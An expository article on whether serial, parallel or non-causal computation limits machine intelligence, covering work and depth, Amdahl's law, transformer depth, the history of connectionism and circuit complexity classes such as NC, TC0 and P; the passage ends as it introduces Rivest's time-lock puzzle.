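# Serial versus parallel and non-causal computation as a limit on machine intelligence

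## What serial, parallel and non-causal computation mean

A computation consists of steps, some of which need the results of others. Steps that do not depend on each other can run at the same time on different processors, and this is parallel computation. A step that needs another's result has to run after it, no matter how many processors are available, and a computation made of such steps is serial, or sequential.

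People have argued for about half a century over whether serial or parallel computation limits machine intelligence. In the 1970s, critics complained that computers did one thing at a time. Today's AI systems run on chips with thousands of small processors working side by side, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite complaint, that such systems do too few steps in a row. In a smaller literature that grew out of physics, researchers ask whether the steps of a computation need a fixed order at all.

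### Work and serial depth

The work of a computation is its total number of steps, however many run at once. Its serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *CME 323*, the lecture notes of a Stanford course on distributed algorithms, measure both with a diagram that has a dot for each elementary operation and an arrow from each operation to any other that uses its result. The work is the number of dots, and the depth is the length of the longest path along the arrows. The computation takes time equal to the work on one processor, and adding processors can reduce that time only as far as the depth.

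The obvious way to add 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total. This takes 1,023 additions, each dependent on the previous one, so the depth is also 1,023. A program can instead add the numbers in pairs, doing 512 additions at once, then 256 on the results, then 128, and so on until one number remains after ten rounds. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth is only 10.

So depth is primarily a property of a method, and a problem's depth is that of the shallowest method that solves it. A problem can therefore look much deeper than it is. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that p processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression with n variables and constants in time 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p, no matter how deeply its brackets nest. A formula with 1,024 terms, each nested inside the next, seems to require about a thousand consecutive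 steps, but with enough processors it takes little more than 40.

Some chains seem impossible to rearrange this way. A cryptographic hash function turns a string of bits into a fixed-length string that looks random. If we run one 1,024 times, each time on the previous output, the work is 1,024 applications, and by any known method the depth is also 1,024. Nobody can begin the 500th application without the output of the 499th, and a guess at a 256-bit output has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of being right.

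There is a proof that repeated hashing must be done serially, but only for an idealised function that is perfectly random and can be inspected only through queries. Blocki, Lee and Zhou (2020), in *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World*, showed that an attacker who can send many queries at once, but only in N − 1 successive rounds, has a negligible chance of finding the result of N applications, even with a quantum computer. No such proof exists for the hash functions in actual use. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, call it reasonable to assume that nobody can run 2⁴⁰ iterations of the standard function SHA-256 in a few seconds, even on specialised hardware. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions when designing public lotteries. If a lottery takes its random number from closing stock prices, a trader who can slightly change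 a few prices at the last minute could try out the possible outcomes and pick a favourable one, unless each outcome takes an hour of unavoidable serial steps to compute.

Repetition alone does not make a problem serial. For example, adding 7 to a number 1,024 times can be reduced to one multiplication and one addition. Liu and colleagues give a physical example in a web companion to their paper. A formula gives the position of a single ball bouncing in a box after any length of time, without following the bounces. With five balls, each collision depends on the ones before it, and no comparable formula is known. Computer scientists call a problem inherently serial if one processor can solve it in a feasible (polynomial) number of steps but, they believe, no feasible number of processors can solve it much faster. The general distinction rests on an unproven conjecture, as Liu and colleagues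 acknowledge.

### Brent's bound and Amdahl's law

Work and depth between them fix the running time on any number of processors to within a factor of two. The upper limit goes by the name of Brent's bound:

work/p ≤ time on p processors ≤ work/p + depth

The proof in Zadeh and Santucci sorts the operations into levels, so that each level needs results only from earlier levels. With p processors, a level of m operations takes m/p steps, rounded up, which is at most m/p + 1. Over all levels, the m/p terms add up to work/p and the extra steps, one per level, add up to the depth, so the total time is at most work/p + depth. The time is also at least the larger of work/p and depth, according to *Work & Span*, course slides from Utrecht University.

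For the two examples the bound works out as follows, with one addition or one application of the hash function counted as one step.

| Processors | Steps to add 1,024 numbers | Brent's bound for the sum | Steps to scramble 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,033 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 36 | 42 | 1,024 |
| 512 | 10 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Beyond 512 processors the sum gains nothing more. The scrambling chain never gained anything.

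Amdahl's law is a better-known but cruder version of the same idea. Suppose a fraction S of a job is strictly serial and the rest divides evenly among the processors. If the job takes one unit of time on one processor, it takes S + (1 − S)/p on p processors, so the speed-up is 1/(S + (1 − S)/p). With 5% of the job serial, ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6. The speed-up never exceeds 20, because the serial 5% takes the same time however many processors there are.

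The law is named after Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) printed no equation. He reported that for about ten years, some 40% of the instructions computers executed in production runs had gone on "housekeeping", the management of data. This work looked sequential to Amdahl, and he judged that it would stay so. He thought a system dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, and he therefore put the maximum speed at five to seven times that of a single processor.

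The University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* notes describe two common ways around Amdahl's law. One is to find a better parallel method, even if it does more total work. The other is to solve larger problems. Suppose the serial part of a job takes N steps and the parallel part takes N². At N = 19, the serial share is 5% and the maximum speedup is 20-fold. At N = 999, the share is 0.1% and the maximum is 1,000-fold. Solving larger problems helps anyone who wants to keep a thousand processors busy, and the notes count the growth of neural networks among its successes. It doesn't help someone who needs the answer to a fixed problem sooner, and the larger job has a serial chain of 999 steps instead of 19.

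### Serial depth in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, 512 in the basic 2017 model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For every position, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A small network then processes each position separately. Since a layer needs only the output of the layer below, it can handle all positions at once. Vaswani and colleagues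 emphasized this advantage over the older recurrent layer, which carries a running state from each token to the next. An attention layer connects all n positions of a text in a constant number of sequential operations, whereas a recurrent layer needs a number that grows with n.

A model that writes text also has a causal mask, which lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. It matters most in training, when the whole text is already available and the model can predict every token in parallel, as long as no position has access to the token it is predicting.

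A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers to the output. It predicts the next token. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. This is called autoregressive decoding.

If each layer counts as one step, a forward pass through a six-layer model has depth 6, whether the prompt holds ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt adds work but no depth. Writing an answer does add depth, because each new token has to go into the first layer before the next pass can start. A 200-token answer therefore has depth 1,200. Liu and colleagues write, "The next token is always a fixed-depth computation; the sentence is not." Chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, bears on the dispute because it adds depth in this way.

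This count treats each layer as one step, but the weighted average in attention is a sum over positions, and summing over 1,024 positions by the pairing method has depth 10. Theorists who place the forward pass in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, allow gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs in one step. The extra depth from writing also may not help, because what the top layer computes gets back to the bottom layer only through the choice of token, and a given model may not put useful intermediate results there.

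### Two meanings of "non-causal"

In machine learning, non-causal attention, more often called bidirectional attention, is attention without the causal mask, so each position can also use later positions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes it as well suited to classifying and labelling text but not to generating it. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a mixture of causal and non-causal attention called a prefix mask, which lets the tokens in a designated opening section all use one another while the rest of the text stays causal. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) records "non-causal decoder" as another name for a model that uses such a mask.

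"Later" means further along in a text that is already in memory, and each layer still runs after the layer below it, so non-causal computation involves nothing unusual about time.

In physics and theoretical computer science, non-causal computation is computation whose steps have no fixed order. Baumeler and Wolf (2016), in *Non-Causal Computation*, study circuits in which a gate's output may loop back and act as an input at an earlier point. If a NOT gate's output feeds its own input, no value on the wire is consistent, because 0 turns into 1 and 1 into 0. If a plain wire is joined to itself, both 0 and 1 are consistent, and nothing determines which one the wire carries. Baumeler and Wolf therefore admit only circuits with exactly one consistent value, meaning that if the function f describes one trip around the loop, exactly one x satisfies f(x) = x. *Tracing the Loop* (2026) starts from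 the same condition.

Research on gravity also led to the idea that events may have no definite order. In general relativity, the distribution of matter affects which events can influence which, and in quantum theory, quantities that can vary can also be indefinite. Hardy (2008), in *Quantum gravity computers*, inferred that a theory uniting the two would probably allow cases where there is no fact about which of two events comes first. *A map of indefinite causal order* (2025) reviews three approaches that grew out of this suggestion and repeats Hardy's question of how anyone could define an algorithm if the order of events is not fixed.

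### Three claims in one dispute

The oldest claim is that doing one step at a time holds machines back. In 1967 Amdahl wrote that "prophets" had been saying for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits, and he argued against them. Vaswani and colleagues later made the claim in machine learning, calling sequential computation a "fundamental constraint" on recurrent networks. The claim is about time. One processor can do whatever p processors do by taking their operations in turn, and it needs at most p times as long. That slowdown may make a project impractical, but it does not make any problem unsolvable in principle.

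A thousand processors cannot in general replace one processor that is a thousand times faster, and on the scrambling chain they do no better than one ordinary processor. A network with a fixed number of layers is more limited still, because its pass ends after the last layer even if the problem needs more steps. Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making all contain inherently serial problems. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) suggests more tentatively that a whole category of capabilities "might be reserved" for models that compute serially.

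Both claims can be true, but of different problems. A serial machine is slow to sum 1,024 numbers, while a chain of 1,024 scramblings is beyond what a shallow machine can compute. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether the tasks that call for intelligence are more like the sum or the chain, and we can't determine that from the definitions alone.

The remaining claim is that causal order itself is the limit, which adding processors or depth does not address. Hardy groups Turing machines, parallel machines and quantum computers as "step computers", because each updates a state at one moment into a state at the next, in however many places at once. Baumeler and Wolf proved that, in a mathematical model, circuits with consistent loops can solve certain tasks in fewer steps than any circuit without them. Hardy noted that building the kind of machine he had in mind would first require a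 theory of quantum gravity, which physicists did not have.

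## The case against one step at a time, 1945 to 1990

The first stored-program computers were designed to work serially. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine for the US Army with five parts: arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. The memory holds instructions as well as numbers, so a user can change the task without rewiring the machine. Most later computers follow this design, although von Neumann's colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania disputed his credit for it.

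Von Neumann argued for serial operation because vacuum tubes were fast. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in binary takes 1,000 to 1,500 elementary steps. Relays needed about 10 milliseconds to switch, so the multiplication would take 10 to 15 seconds one step at a time, and designers of relay machines therefore did many steps at once. A vacuum tube reacts in about a microsecond, so the same multiplication takes about a millisecond without any overlap. Von Neumann therefore proposed "never performing two operations simultaneously" if overlapping them would add many parts. He expected a simpler machine to be more reliable and its tubes to run faster. He also noted that everyone until then had favored the opposite approach, and that the best compromise would depend on the tubes available.

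### One path to memory

In such a machine, the processor uses a single connection to memory to fetch each instruction, fetch the numbers it needs and send back the result. The ten-round method of adding 1,024 numbers works only if all the numbers are available at the start. If they arrive one at a time, delivery alone takes 1,024 trips, and extra adders are idle almost all the time.

John Backus, who had led the creation of the programming language Fortran at IBM, named this problem in his Turing Award lecture, published in 1978. In his definition, reprinted in *Backus liberated* (2007), a von Neumann computer has a processor, a store and a tube between them that can carry only one word at a time, which he called the "von Neumann bottleneck". He thought programmers had also picked up the habit of working one word at a time. High Scalability's *Paper* quotes him calling the assignment statement,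 which stores one value under one name, the bottleneck of programming languages. To multiply two lists pair by pair and add up the results, a Fortran programmer writes a loop that handles one pair after another, though no product depends on any other. Backus proposed a notation in which the programmer applies multiplication to all the pairs and then combines the results, so a machine could do the multiplications at the same time.

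*Random Remarks* (1978), notes on the lecture in the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, makes the obvious objection that parallelism is what solves the bottleneck, and that programmers can express it in sequential notation too. *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982) also called for computer designs that made much better use of parallelism. But ordinary processors kept getting faster, and Tim Smithers suggests in a mailing-list message, *liberated?*, that this is why people neglected Backus's paper.

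### Comparisons with the brain

Von Neumann returned to the subject in lectures left unfinished at his death in 1957 and published as a book the next year. He estimated that a neuron takes about a hundredth of a second to fire and recover, which made the tubes and transistors of the time 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the brain fits 100 million to a billion times as many parts into the same volume, so it could do about 10,000 times as many operations in the same time if its parts worked simultaneously. He concluded that large natural systems would tend to be parallel and large artificial ones serial. He also warned that parallel and serial operation are not freely interchangeable, because some operations need the results of others and a machine that does parallel work in sequence needs extra memory for intermediate results.

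He had a separate reason to think the brain's chains of steps are short. Long calculations magnify early errors. If each step increases an error by 5%, 425 steps multiply it by a billion. Computers kept such errors small by carrying ten or twelve decimal digits. Neurons signal quantities by how often they fire, which he thought gave a precision of only two or three digits. At 5% per step, an error of one part in a thousand grows as large as the quantity itself after about 140 steps. He inferred that the brain's own mathematics has less "logical depth" than ours, and gave the example of the retina, which reorganises an image in three consecutive steps.

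Von Neumann still considered the nervous system digital at first sight. According to *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland went further in their introduction to a later edition of his book, calling the brain "a massively parallel analog machine".

The best-known version of the argument comes from Feldman and Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). They objected that cognitive scientists had modelled the mind almost exclusively on serial computers. A neuron needs a few milliseconds per step, and a person can recognise a face or a word in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds a step, that leaves time for about 100 steps in a row. Programs of the day needed millions of steps for comparable tasks, so the brain must be carrying out many operations at once.

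The figure of a hundred steps is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The one-millisecond delay that von Neumann assumed in 1945 would give 500 steps, and the 15-millisecond recovery time in his later lectures would give 33, both far below a million.

So quick recognition must use a method of low serial depth, at least if we count depth in neuron steps. But a single neuron may combine thousands of inputs in one step. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten successive rounds, so a hundred neuron steps might be about a thousand additions deep. The count also leaves out the years of learning that set the connections.

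Slower thought allows many more steps. Someone who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, and the argument gives no reason to think most of them are unnecessary.

The hundred-step argument also doesn't prove that a serial computer could never recognise a face. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the number of connections in the brain at about 10¹⁴. If every connection took part in each of the hundred steps, the total would be 10¹⁶ operations. A Cray supercomputer of the 1980s, at about 100 million multiplications a second, would have needed about three years. That was too slow to be practical, but a cleverer serial method might need far fewer operations. Evolution had only slow components to build with, so it could not have found a method that depends on a long, fast sequence of steps.

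Parallel hardware has limits of its own. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* gives the example of a vision system with a separate unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. More than a million cells carry the signal from each eye, so the system would need on the order of 10¹² units, but the whole brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons.

### Networks and parallel machines of the 1980s

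Feldman and Ballard favoured an alternative, connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a value. A group around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland developed the approach in two volumes published in 1986, under the name parallel distributed processing. *Perspectives in Memory Research* explains that memory and processing are closely intertwined in such a network, because it stores information by changing its connection strengths. The network therefore has no tube between processor and store. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Geoffrey Hinton gave the networks' resemblance to the brain as one of two main reasons for studying them.

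The 1986 group trained networks of several layers by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error in the output and adjusts that connection accordingly. They mostly simulated the networks on serial computers, so the method did not depend on the success of parallel hardware, and AI companies still use it. The group thought that anything that takes a person much longer than half a second has a serial component. They described long multiplication on paper as a series of quick recognitions, in which each digit the person writes becomes part of what they see at the next step.

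Danny Hillis, then a student at MIT, wanted to build parallel hardware for AI. He complained that most of the silicon in a conventional computer was memory, and that nearly all of it was idle at any moment. His Connection Machine, which went on sale in 1986, distributed the memory among as many as 65,536 tiny processors that all carried out the same instruction on their own data. Many customers used it for scientific simulation. His company, Thinking Machines, switched to a smaller number of standard processors in 1991 and filed for bankruptcy in 1994. The graphics chips that now run most AI systems similarly apply shared instructions to many pieces of data.

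Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Researchers would write knowledge as logical rules, and parallel machines would draw up to a billion inferences a second from them. After ten years and roughly 400 million dollars, the project had produced a parallel programming language and working prototypes with up to 512 processors, but they found hardly any commercial use. By then, ordinary workstations were fast and cheap enough to remove most of the demand for special hardware. This outcome is evidence about the computer market of the 1980s, but it is weak evidence about whether intelligence needs parallel processing.

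### The connectedness result

The case for parallelism also faced a mathematical objection older than Backus's lecture. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied a very simple parallel recogniser. Their perceptron works on a grid of black and white squares. Any number of detectors run at the same time, each checking a few squares and outputting yes or no. The perceptron adds up these outputs with fixed weights and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Its order is the largest number of squares any one detector checks.

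Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron of fixed order can tell, on grids of every size, whether the black squares form a single connected figure. Their proof uses a grid of 2m + 1 rows, each 4m² squares long. Every odd row is black, and the m even rows are white except for any scattered black squares. The figure is connected exactly when each even row has at least one black square to join the black rows on either side, so the perceptron must be able to tell whether any of these m rows is entirely white.

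Suppose it can, and its order is k. The answer doesn't depend on where in a row the black squares lie, so Minsky and Papert could average over all rearrangements within rows and write the total as a polynomial of degree at most k in x₁, …, xₘ, the numbers of black squares in the even rows. They then set xᵢ = (t − 2i + 1)² and let t run through the integers from 0 to 2m. When t is odd, one of these rows is empty and the answer must be no; when t is even, none is empty and the answer must be yes. The total thus crosses the threshold 2m times, which requires a polynomial in t of degree at least 2m. But each xᵢ has degree 2 in t, so the total has degree at most 2k, and k must be at least m.

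With m = 10, the grid has 21 rows of 400 squares, and some detector must examine at least ten squares, no matter how many detectors there are. This minimum grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

A short serial program can easily tell whether a figure is connected. It marks one black square, keeps marking the black neighbours of marked squares until it finds no more, and then checks whether any black square is still unmarked. People seem to need a similar process. The cover of the book shows two spiral-like figures, only one of which is connected, and most readers have to follow the lines to tell which.

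The theorem does not apply to networks with several layers, like those the 1986 group trained. It also doesn't show that connectedness has to be computed serially. With enough processors, a parallel program can merge neighbouring pieces into larger and larger ones, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. The perceptron fails because it has only one round of limited detectors, followed by a single vote.

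### Serial processing in human thought

Some of the best evidence that people think serially comes from experiments in which they do two things at once. A typical subject presses a key to identify a tone, then names a letter that appears after it. The subject names the letter at the usual speed if it appears a second after the tone, but if it appears a tenth of a second after, the answer is late, often by a few hundred milliseconds. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The standard explanation is that the brain can perceive both signals at once but has to choose one response before it starts choosing the other.

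Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, infer from the delay that central processing is strictly serial. That may be too strong, since Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that some people lose almost all of the delay with practice. Even so, central processing seems much less parallel than the senses. The retina sends out a million signals in parallel, and the primary visual cortex handles them in about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each. But people at a party follow one conversation at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

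Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. An advanced typist produces two words, or ten characters, a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, 100 million times the estimated rate for behaviour. That estimate is rough, since the rates they collected range from 4.9 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

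One objection is that people absorb far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister reply with a study of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world in which edges spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, but learning that fact perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that he doubted the estimate had captured the full flow of information. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the rate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, such as which key someone hits but not how hard.

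The figure is also weak evidence about serial depth, because it measures only output, not the computation behind it. Choosing among 30 legal chess moves yields about five bits. A player who thinks for five minutes therefore produces less than 0.02 bits per second, whether the thinking was one long chain of steps or a thousand short chains in parallel. The refractory period is better evidence, because it shows that one decision is delayed until another is finished.

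## Problems that more processors do not speed up

Programmers can easily misjudge which computations have to run in sequence. *Parallel Computing* (Madden, 2010) gives a loop that computes the Fibonacci numbers as an example of a serial program. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so the loop can't compute the 1,000th without the 999th. Madden writes that no processor design can speed the loop up much unless the programmer changes the method.

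A better method combines many steps into one. Each step turns a pair of neighbouring numbers (a, b) into (b, a + b). Two steps give (a + b, a + 2b), and four give (2a + 3b, 3a + 5b). However many steps are combined, each new number is a fixed multiple of a plus a fixed multiple of b. Applying a combined rule twice doubles the number of steps it covers, so ten doublings produce a rule for 1,024 steps.

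A chain of dependent steps in one program proves little about whether the problem itself requires such a chain, because another method might avoid it. In the 1970s, theorists began to work out what it would mean for every possible method to be slow, even with more processors.

### NC, TC0 and P

They described parallel methods as Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, where each gate has at most two inputs. The total work is the number of gates, called the circuit's size, and the serial depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method is a family of circuits, one for each input length n. A simple program must be able to generate the circuit for any given n.

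P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the input. NC (short for "Nick's class", after Nicholas Pippenger) contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose size is polynomial in n and whose depth is at most a fixed power of log n. Within NC, NC1 allows depth proportional to log n, and NC2 to its square. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square about 400. NC lies inside P because one processor can evaluate a circuit of polynomial size gate by gate.

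Theorists place a transformer's forward pass in TC0, a class of problems solved by circuits of constant depth. The gates in these circuits accept any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. Two-input gates can count the 1s among n inputs in depth proportional to log n, so TC0 lies inside NC1, which allows that depth. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC, which allows depth up to any fixed power of log n. The same counting argument shows that TC and NC contain the same problems.

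Each class below includes all those above it.

| Class | Depth for n input bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | constant, with majority gates | multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | combining n shuffles of five objects |
| NC | a fixed power of log n | solving linear equations |
| P | polynomial in n | finding the output of a circuit |

### The circuit value problem

In January 1975 Richard Ladner published a short proof that the circuit value problem is at least as hard to parallelise as any other problem in P. The problem is to find the output of a given circuit on given inputs. Here is a small instance with inputs a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1.

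| Gate | Rule | Value | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | a AND b | 0 | 1 |
| g2 | b OR c | 1 | 1 |
| g3 | NOT g1 | 1 | 2 |
| g4 | g2 AND g3 | 1 | 3 |
| g5 | g1 OR g4 | 1 | 4 |

One processor takes five steps if it evaluates the gates in order, which is the standard method described in Dawar's *Complexity Theory*. Using two processors reduces this to four rounds, and using a thousand does not reduce it further. This circuit has a shortcut, because g3, g4 and g5 together compute g1 OR g2, so its output can be found in two rounds. But a fast parallel method for the problem would have to work on every circuit, including those with millions of gates and no visible shortcut.

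Brent's method for flattening nested expressions doesn't carry over to circuits. An expression uses each intermediate result once, but a circuit can send one gate's output to several places, as this one does with g1. Rewriting a circuit as an expression therefore requires copying the shared part for every use. If each of 50 layers uses the layer below twice, the expression contains 2⁵⁰ copies of the bottom layer, about a thousand trillion. The problem is much easier for expressions alone. Wikipedia's *Circuit Value Problem* credits Samuel Buss with a 1987 proof that this case is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and is as hard as any problem there.

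Every problem in P reduces to the circuit value problem because a circuit can reproduce the run of any program. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape of squares and rewrites one square per step. If it runs for 1,000 steps, we can write out the tape after each step as a row beneath the previous one. The content of each square then depends only on the same square and its two neighbours in the row above, and the same small circuit can compute it everywhere. The machine can reach at most 2,001 squares in 1,000 steps, so about two million copies of the small circuit can be joined into one that reproduces the whole run and outputs the program's answer.

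The translation into a circuit has to be easy, because a translator allowed polynomial time could solve the problem itself and produce a one-gate circuit with the right output. Umans, in *Complexity Theory Lectures*, therefore uses translators whose working memory is only proportional to log n. Anything computable with so little memory is in NC, so a fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would yield one for every problem in P. A problem in P is called P-complete if every problem in P can be translated into it this way.

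In a 1995 book, Raymond Greenlaw, James Hoover and Walter Ruzzo listed well over a hundred P-complete problems, including linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints). Nobody has found an NC method for any of them.

Whether a problem is P-complete can depend on exactly what output is required. Gaussian elimination, the textbook way to solve linear equations, repeatedly picks one equation and uses it to simplify the others. Predicting which equations the usual version will pick is P-complete. But Laszlo Csanky showed in 1976 that solving the equations is in NC, using a method that doesn't make those choices.

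Extra processors can still be very useful on a P-complete problem. Suppose a circuit has a million gates in a thousand layers of a thousand. A thousand processors can evaluate it in 1,000 rounds, while a single processor needs a million steps. But as far as anyone knows, even a million more processors couldn't reduce the thousand rounds to a few hundred for every such circuit.

### Shuffling five objects

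The best-known complete problem for NC1 is to work out where five cups on a table end up after a list of n shuffles, each a rearrangement of the five positions. Any two successive shuffles amount to a single shuffle, so we don't have to follow the cups one shuffle at a time. As with the Fibonacci steps, n shuffles combine in about log₂ n rounds, which puts the problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is also as hard as any problem in NC1, because shuffles can simulate logic gates.

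Let shuffle A move the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let shuffle B move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. To compute "x AND y", make these four moves in order:

- A, if x is true
- B, if y is true
- the reverse of A, if x is true
- the reverse of B, if y is true

If x is false, only B and its reverse happen, and every cup returns to its starting position. If y is false, A and its reverse cancel in the same way. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, because the order of shuffles matters. The cup in position 1 ends up in position 3, the cup in 3 ends up in 2, 2 in 5, 5 in 4 and 4 in 1. The final position of one cup therefore gives the value of x AND y.

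The result is again a cycle through all five positions, so the whole sequence can replace a single input in a larger AND, after some relabelling of positions. To get NOT, we follow the sequence with the reverse of its cycle, so that "true" leaves the cups in place and "false" moves them. This extra shuffle merges into the last one without adding length. An OR needs only an AND and some NOTs. Each layer of gates thus multiplies the number of shuffles by at most four. A circuit of depth 10 becomes at most about a million shuffles, and one of depth log₂ n becomes at most n², which is still polynomial.

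This construction needs at least five cups. With four or fewer, sequences of the form "A, B, reverse A, reverse B" cancel completely once they are nested three deep.

Nobody knows how to track five cups through n shuffles with TC0 circuits, although these circuits can multiply numbers with thousands of digits. If they could track the cups, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most theorists doubt. Researchers therefore use this problem to study state tracking in transformers.

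### What nobody has proved

The claim that P-complete problems are inherently serial depends on the conjecture that NC differs from P, which nobody has proved. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, in which case circuits of constant depth and polynomial size could solve every problem that a serial computer solves in polynomial time. Umans presents P-completeness as a way to work around such gaps in proof. For example, theorists can't yet prove that any problem in P needs more than logarithmic memory, but they can identify the problems most likely to need more.

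The proven limits apply to weaker circuits. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, showed that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomially many gates to tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Adding majority gates makes the task easy. For circuits of two-input gates, the greatest depth anyone has proved necessary for a specific problem in P is about 3 log₂ n, where n is the input length in bits, or roughly 60 for a million-bit input.

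The main evidence that some problems are inherently serial is that nobody has found a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem in about fifty years. This is decent evidence, since a fast parallel method for one would give fast parallel methods for all of them, and people have tried to parallelise many of these problems for practical reasons.

### Trading hardware for depth

Shallow methods often take more total steps than deep ones. Madden compares two ways to find the shortest route through a network. Dijkstra's algorithm settles one junction at a time and takes about n log n steps on a sparse network of n junctions. The Bellman-Ford algorithm updates many junctions at once but takes about n² steps in total. On a map with a million junctions, Dijkstra's algorithm takes about 20 million steps and Bellman-Ford about a trillion, so Bellman-Ford would need about 50,000 processors just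 to match the speed of Dijkstra's algorithm on one. The definition of NC does not account for such differences, because it counts any polynomial number of gates as feasible.

With unlimited hardware, a shallow circuit could solve any yes-or-no problem with an n-bit input. The circuit would store a table of all 2ⁿ possible inputs with their answers, compare the actual input with every row at once and output the matching answer. With two-input gates, its depth would be about n + log₂ n, however long the original computation took. But the table would need about a million rows for a 20-bit input and about 10⁹⁰ for a 300-bit input, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to compute the answers. Liu and colleagues exclude exponentially large networks as inefficient for these reasons.

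Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed in 1985 that a parallel machine can do any T steps of a Turing machine in about √T steps. A simple way to do this is to split a run of a million steps into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. During one block, the Turing machine can reach only the 2,001 squares centered on its position at the start of the block. For each possible content of those squares, a separate processor works out what the Turing machine would do in the next 1,000 steps and stores the result in a table. Building the table takes about 1,000 steps, and the run then needs one lookup per block, for a total of about 2,000 steps. But if each square holds one of two symbols, there are 2²⁰⁰¹ possible contents, so the method needs about 10⁶⁰² processors.

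A table of realistic size saves much less time. Blocks of ten steps involve 21 squares, which have about two million possible contents. The run then takes about 100,000 lookups, which is a tenfold speed-up. Each further step per block makes the table four times larger.

The memory a computation needs can also be cut to about the square root of its number of steps, without extra hardware. Shalunov (2025, *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*) cites Ryan Williams's proof that T steps of a Turing machine need only about √(T log T) cells of memory, and gives a direct method for evaluating a circuit of s gates in roughly √s memory. These methods save memory by recomputing results, so they don't shorten the chain of steps.

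### Rivest's time-lock puzzle

P-completeness concerns the hardest instances of a problem. It doesn't provide a way to construct a particular chain of steps that nobody can shorten, and cryptographers need such chains. In 1996 Ronald Rivest of MIT, with Adi Shamir and David Wagner, proposed the time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a chosen number of steps one after another. Rivest (2019) introduces the idea in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking whether two women can have a baby in 4.5 months.

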